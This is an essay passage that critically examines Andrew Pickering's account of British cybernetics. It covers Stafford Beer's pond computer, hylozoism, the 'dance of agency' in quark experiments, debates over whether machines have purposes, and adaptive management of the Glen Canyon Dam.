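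Pickering isn't much troubled by systems whose workings are opaque. Davenport asked him about AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by trial and error, and said nobody can extract a real representation from it. Pickering replied that all knowledge develops in a "black box way", because we never know what will work until we have tried it. His objection to neural networks, the kind of program AlphaGo uses, was that they basically recognise patterns, while people don't walk around pointing at things and saying "cat" or "dog". This objection fits programs that label photographs better than AlphaGo, which has to choose moves against an opponent.

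Reservoir computing comes closer to Beer's tank, as an online essay on his pond, *Cybernetic dreams*, points out. The reservoir is any complex system that is cheap to run and easy to connect, such as a randomly wired network. Engineers feed signals in, leave its insides alone, and train only the connections at the edges. In the simplest case they take several readings, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, and compute an output

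*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*.

Researchers choose the weights *w* that bring the output *y* closest to the right answers on a set of examples. One such system, with only 88 memristors (electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them), could recognise handwritten digits. They have also proposed reservoirs made of living material kept in the laboratory.

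This suggests a remedy for the ambiguous photocell. With twenty photocells around the tank, a passing leech would darken one or two of them and a growth of algae would darken them all, so a weighted sum of their readings could distinguish the two. But to set the weights, the engineer needs examples with known right answers, which Beer did not have. The weights also stay correct only while the reservoir responds as it did during training. Beer chose a pond because it would adapt, and each time it did, somebody would have to recalculate the weights.

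## What does Pickering mean by hylozoism and nonhuman agency?

Beer looked for a controller in ponds because he thought matter was already active, a view Pickering calls hylozoism. The English philosopher Ralph Cudworth coined the word in 1678 from the Greek for matter (*hyle*) and life (*zoe*). Historians have found the doctrine that matter is alive in early Greek thinkers such as Thales. Cudworth attacked it as a form of atheism. A century later Immanuel Kant objected that matter is inert, meaning that it changes its motion only when something outside acts on it, whereas a living thing can set itself in motion.

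Pickering (2008), in *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics*, calls hylozoism a slippery word and uses it for "a kind of spiritually charged wonder at the performativity and agency of matter". Performativity here means the capacity to do things. In *The Cybernetic Brain* he defines hylozoism as the idea that nature is active and that spirit runs through it. Unlike the feeling of wonder, the idea about spirit is a claim that may be false. According to its abstract, "Beyond Design" discusses Beer's "hylozoist ontology of matter, mind and spirit", so Pickering attributes both the feeling and the claim to Beer.

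### Beer's sea and Beer's God

Pickering draws his evidence from three texts that Beer wrote over more than twenty years. The earliest is a 1964 poem, "Computers, the Irish Sea", in which Beer describes the sea as writing equations in foam and taking account of variables that navigators cannot list. He calls the sea "a bigger brain than mine".

Beer reprinted the poem in 1986 in *Pebbles to Computers*, an illustrated history of computing, and explained the idea beside a photograph of a river in Quebec. He thought that only water could simulate the moving water in full detail, with the exact wind and tide as input, and that only water could express the result. He concluded that "nature's computers are that which they compute".

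People want to use a computer to learn about something other than the computer itself, or about something that has not happened yet. Water does flow without anyone solving equations, and simulating it takes a great deal of work, but a navigator who has to plan today still needs a tide table because the Irish Sea won't show tomorrow's tide until tomorrow. The poem also praises the sea for getting the answer right every time, but this praise is empty because whatever the water does counts as the answer.

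Beer's other example in the book is a bathroom cistern. A float rises with the water and shuts off the supply, so nobody has to measure the level. Here the result can be right or wrong, since a stuck float can flood the bathroom. But the right level is the one somebody chose when fitting the float, so the cistern is a poor example of nature being "in charge", as Beer put it.

Beer made the religious argument in "Cybernetics and the Knowledge of God", an essay he published in 1965, when he was a Catholic. He wrote that a human brain has about ten billion neurons, so there is a limit to what anyone can understand, and some things must lie beyond it. The greatest of these is "that there is anything" at all. Beer argued that science cannot explain this, and he defined God as whatever explains it.

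He added that people can feel the effects of something they cannot understand. He imagined the secret police raiding a house to take children hostage. The loving parents have no time to explain, and suddenly tie up their child, gag him and lock him in a dark cellar. The child concludes that things can happen without causes.

Pickering notes that God is an odd explanation here, because Beer defines God only by the mystery that God is supposed to explain. He therefore takes Beer to mean that matter and spirit are one, or two aspects of the same thing. The essay doesn't require this reading. The parents in the story are separate from the child and have their own reasons, which fits the ordinary Christian belief in a God distinct from the world at least as well.

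### An extension of cybernetics, or cybernetics itself?

*The Cybernetic Brain* offers two ways to relate this spirituality to the rest of Beer's work. Readers who dislike talk of spirit can treat hylozoism as an extension of cybernetics and leave it out. Those who accept that existence is a brute mystery, and are willing to call that mystery spiritual, can say that hylozoism is cybernetics, taken more seriously than before.

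The identity is easy to accept on those terms, because "spirit" then only names the unexplained fact that things exist. Beer believed much more than this. He later left the Church, practised and taught tantric yoga, and described nine levels of consciousness, from the single neuron to the cosmos. Pickering grants that the details came from the tantric tradition, not cybernetics.

Beer's last major project also suggests that the two can be separated. *Beyond Dispute* (1994) describes team syntegrity, his method for running a meeting without a fixed agenda. By Pickering's account, its first ten chapters are entirely secular, and the spiritual material fills the last four. Someone could run such a meeting after reading only the first ten, so the evidence favours treating Beer's spirituality as an extension.

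### From surprise to spirit

Pickering's hylozoism combines three claims: that matter acts in ways that surprise us, that some piece of nature probably already does what we need, and that spirit runs through nature. Plenty of evidence supports the first, from Pask's threads to the cockroach that drove Hertz's robot into walls. The question is whether that evidence gives any support to the other two.

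Pickering describes Beer's approach as "a faith in the agency of matter", meaning that some part of nature can probably help with whatever we are trying to do. His 2008 paper illustrates the idea with the music of Alvin Lucier, who used the electrical rhythms of the brain to control sound-making equipment. Because the rhythms already existed, Lucier could make music with "a few electrodes and wires" and without long training in composition.

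Surprise alone does not make such luck likely, since a material can surprise us by being useless. It can even count against the material, because something that does the job today may surprise us tomorrow by stopping. A better argument would appeal to the sheer number of things in the world. Suppose that one material in a million could run a factory and that there are ten million materials to choose from. If each has an independent chance, the probability that at least one would work is

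1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995.

So a suitable material almost certainly exists. But someone who tests one material a day, with no idea where to look, would need about a million days on average, or more than 2,700 years, to find it. In 1959 Beer described his search as "almost unbounded", yet he experimented with only a handful of materials.

The claim is more convincing for simpler needs. Bakers raised bread with yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. They could see at once whether the dough had risen, and they didn't need the yeast to respond to changes in the price of flour.

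The usefulness of nature doesn't support the claim about spirit either, since yeast raises dough whether or not there is any spirit in it. Beer reached that claim differently, by moving from the limits of knowledge to the mystery of existence. Pickering recognises that the economy is unknowable in a more ordinary way than existence is. We can understand many parts of an economy but cannot hold them all in mind at once. But he treats the mystery of existence as the same unknowability taken to "the Nth degree", with N infinite, which understates the difference. A larger brain, or a team of economists, could grasp more of an economy, but a larger brain would not obviously help anyone explain why there is something rather than nothing.

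### The dance of agency

Pickering's later account of agency doesn't require spirit. In *What Is Agency?*, Pickering (2024) starts from what the philosopher Samir Okasha calls the minimal concept of agency, "simply that of doing something or behaving". A magnet that lifts a piece of steel has agency in this sense. Agency in this sense requires no goal, awareness or life, so Kant's objection to living matter doesn't apply.

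His main example comes from physics. Quarks are the particles that make up protons and neutrons, and their electric charges are one-third or two-thirds of an electron's. From the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, physicists ran a series of experiments to look for free quarks, meaning quarks outside larger particles. They used a magnetic field to float tiny grains of graphite, and later small steel cylinders, between two metal plates. The plates applied an electric field from the side, and the physicists worked out the charge on each sample from how it moved. A charge of one-third of an electron's would have been evidence of a free quark.

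The samples repeatedly behaved in ways the physicists' theory of their apparatus did not predict. Early on, the plates should have been as close together as possible according to their theory, but the experimenters got credible results only after moving them further apart. They eventually revised their theories, but they responded mainly by changing the apparatus and seeing what it did next. Pickering calls this back-and-forth, the subject of *The Mangle of Practice*, a dance of agency.

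Pickering concludes that action comes before knowledge, and that what scientists know depends on what they and their instruments do. The example supports him on the order of events, since the physicists moved the plates before they could explain why it helped. But they needed some idea of what a believable charge would look like to tell a credible result from a fault, so they relied partly on what they already knew to decide when to stop tinkering.

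A surprise also doesn't show that the samples did anything new. Pickering defines emergence as the appearance of unpredictable novelty in what the world does, but a fixed world can surprise people too if they understand it poorly. The grains may have been following the same laws all along while the physicists misunderstood the fields around them.

The physicists eventually built levitation systems they could rely on, and several times felt sure enough to publish. Pickering calls such arrangements islands of stability. In them, surprises become rarer, and it becomes reasonable to treat the people and the apparatus as separate things. The finished apparatus can then count as an agent that produced the result, in this case that there were no free quarks. He describes the islands as "hard to find, rare and precious", and says that both science and everyday life are built on them.

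This reverses the usual order of explanation, in which an agent exists first and then acts. For Pickering, activity is everywhere, and agents form and dissolve as arrangements become stable or break down. Each agent also consists of smaller ones. The quark apparatus, for example, contained a levitation system and an electrical measuring system, and these contained power supplies and circuits.

### Does a thermostat have a purpose?

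The quark apparatus did things but had no goal, since only the physicists wanted a result. Pickering uses the thermostat to get from minimal agency to purpose. A strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes and works a switch that controls the heating, which in turn changes the temperature. Each part has only minimal agency, but together with the room they form a loop that keeps the temperature steady. Pickering regards keeping it steady as the machine's own goal.

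A reliable thermostat responds to the weather in expected ways, but some cybernetic machines were less predictable. In 1948 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small robots he called tortoises, which steered round obstacles and headed for lights. After he added a learning circuit, he found their behaviour incomprehensible. Pickering calls this inscrutability, and takes it to show that a few simple parts can produce an almost endless range of behaviour.

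Pickering sees the homeostat's rewiring as active search, whereas a thermostat only responds. He concedes that a unit with 25 settings gives only a "sawn-off version" of open-ended search.

The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson rejects the step from machines to organisms. In *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013), he argues that a machine serves the ends of its maker or user, while an organism acts on its own behalf to keep itself going. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, but the pump in an air conditioner works for the good of its owner. Organisms also make and repair their own parts, whereas a machine needs someone outside it to notice and replace a broken part.

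Pickering replies that it "seems forced" to deny that thermostats, tortoises and homeostats have purposes of their own. He and Nicholson disagree partly because they use different tests for purpose. Pickering asks what steers the behaviour, which in a thermostat is the feedback loop, while Nicholson asks who benefits. If someone turns the dial from 20 degrees to 10, the thermostat will maintain 10 degrees just as reliably and be no better or worse off, so by Nicholson's test the goal belongs to the person who turned the dial.

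Pickering finds it harder to dispute another of Nicholson's distinctions, that organisms organise themselves and need a constant flow of energy to do so. He suggests Pask's threads as the non-living case to consider. Unlike a thermostat, a thread helps to keep itself in existence by carrying current, although Pask supplied that current.

The argument also bears on Beer's pond. Nicholson allows that people can give organisms extra functions by domesticating them, though the organisms go on living for themselves. If he is right, *Daphnia* already had an end of their own, which was to stay alive, and Beer's difficulty was to make that end depend on a steel mill. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces how the comparison between organisms and artefacts shaped the debate about purpose through the twentieth century. The subtitle, *Beyond the Artifact Model of Teleology*, suggests a wish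 to move past the comparison altogether. (Teleology is the study of purposes.)

### Hayek, the Navy and the police

Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, raised a political objection in his review of *The Cybernetic Brain*. Goodwin reports in *Is the Network a Brain?* that Mirowski called Beer "a slightly wackier Herbert Simon", referring to the American decision-making theorist and artificial intelligence pioneer. Mirowski also compared Beer with the economist Friedrich Hayek and accused Pickering of refusing to discuss the resemblance. Goodwin checked the book's index and reference list and found Hayek in neither, which he considers a curious omission.

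Beer's view of the economy does resemble Hayek's. Hayek argued that no planner could gather all the knowledge scattered among the people in an economy, and that market prices coordinate their actions without anyone having to. Beer also thought the economy too complex to describe in full, and wanted a process that would adapt without anyone understanding it. But Hayek's argument led him to oppose central planning, while Beer went to work for a socialist government in Chile. People who agree that an economy is unknowable can still disagree about how to run it. This is a problem for Pickering, who presents the cybernetic view of the world as the basis for a different kind of politics.

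According to Goodwin, Mirowski also pointed out that the US Office of Naval Research funded the supposedly anti-establishment Pask for fifteen years. This funding makes British cybernetics look less like an alternative to the military kind, though it does not show that Pask's machines had a military use.

An older criticism is that cybernetics is a science of control and policing. In his 2025 talk, Pickering grants that it can be, and complains that the Cybernetics Society had recently tried to popularise the field with an event about policing the internet. He concluded from that event that wrongdoers have far more variety than the police ever will. By Ashby's law, the police should therefore expect to fail. But a government can also try to reduce other people's variety, for example by locking them up, which is consistent with Ashby's law.

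*The Cybernetic Brain* makes a similar concession about the viable system model, Beer's plan for organising a firm. Pickering agrees with critics that managers could easily turn it into a system of surveillance and command. He finds it hard to imagine the same happening with team syntegrity, in which thirty people discuss twelve topics. Each person belongs to two groups of five, so ideas pass between groups and nobody is in a position to direct the rest. Beer based both schemes on the same view of the world, so syntegrity's protection against control comes from the way he arranged the people.

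### A story and a river

If so much depends on the arrangement, what does the shared view of the world explain? In an essay on Beer, Pickering set out to show that all of Beer's projects worked out a single cybernetic ontology. In the 2025 talk, he admits that he made up the story of what the cyberneticians had in common, and adds that none of them even used the word "ontology". He now defends the story as more fundamental than any of the writings he drew it from. He says it also links the projects that fascinate him and opens up possibilities for new ones.

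The links are weak evidence, because Pickering says his story covers only some of the cyberneticians' work. A historian who selects projects that fit a pattern will find that pattern in them. The promise of new projects is easier to test. In *Acting with the World*, Pickering (2025) applies the story to floods, farming and fire, and looks for people who adapt their actions to what nature tends to do.

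In a later essay, Pickering summarises one of the cases, the Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, completed in 1963. The dam stored water and generated electricity as planned, but it drastically reduced the sediment flowing downstream. Sandbanks eroded, native fish and plants declined, and species from elsewhere moved in. In 1983 an emergency release of water from the reservoir unintentionally rebuilt some of the sandbanks for a time.

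Engineers then began to release artificial floods, measure the effects and adjust the next flood. The sandbanks kept wearing away between floods, so the engineers timed later releases for periods when heavy rain had filled two tributaries below the dam, the Paria and the Little Colorado, with extra sediment. This worked better, and the floods now rebuild beaches and sandbars, though they have to be repeated.

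Pickering describes this as a dance of agency, in which the engineers find out "what nature wants to do". It also modestly supports the idea that nature may already contain what we need, since the tributaries were carrying the missing sediment anyway. But the engineers knew what sediment does and measured where it went, and Pickering acknowledges that science plays a larger part here than in most of his cases. The dam is also still there, and the engineers do the adapting themselves. Unlike Beer's manager, they never planned to withdraw.

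The river needs only minimal agency for any of this. Its "wants" are tendencies, such as dropping sand where the current slows. The same essay discusses Amazonian shamans, who communicate with spirits that can choose to help or kill them. Pickering counts this too as acting with the agency of nature. But choosing whom to kill requires much more agency than just doing something, and the success of the floods is no evidence that anything in nature can make such a choice.
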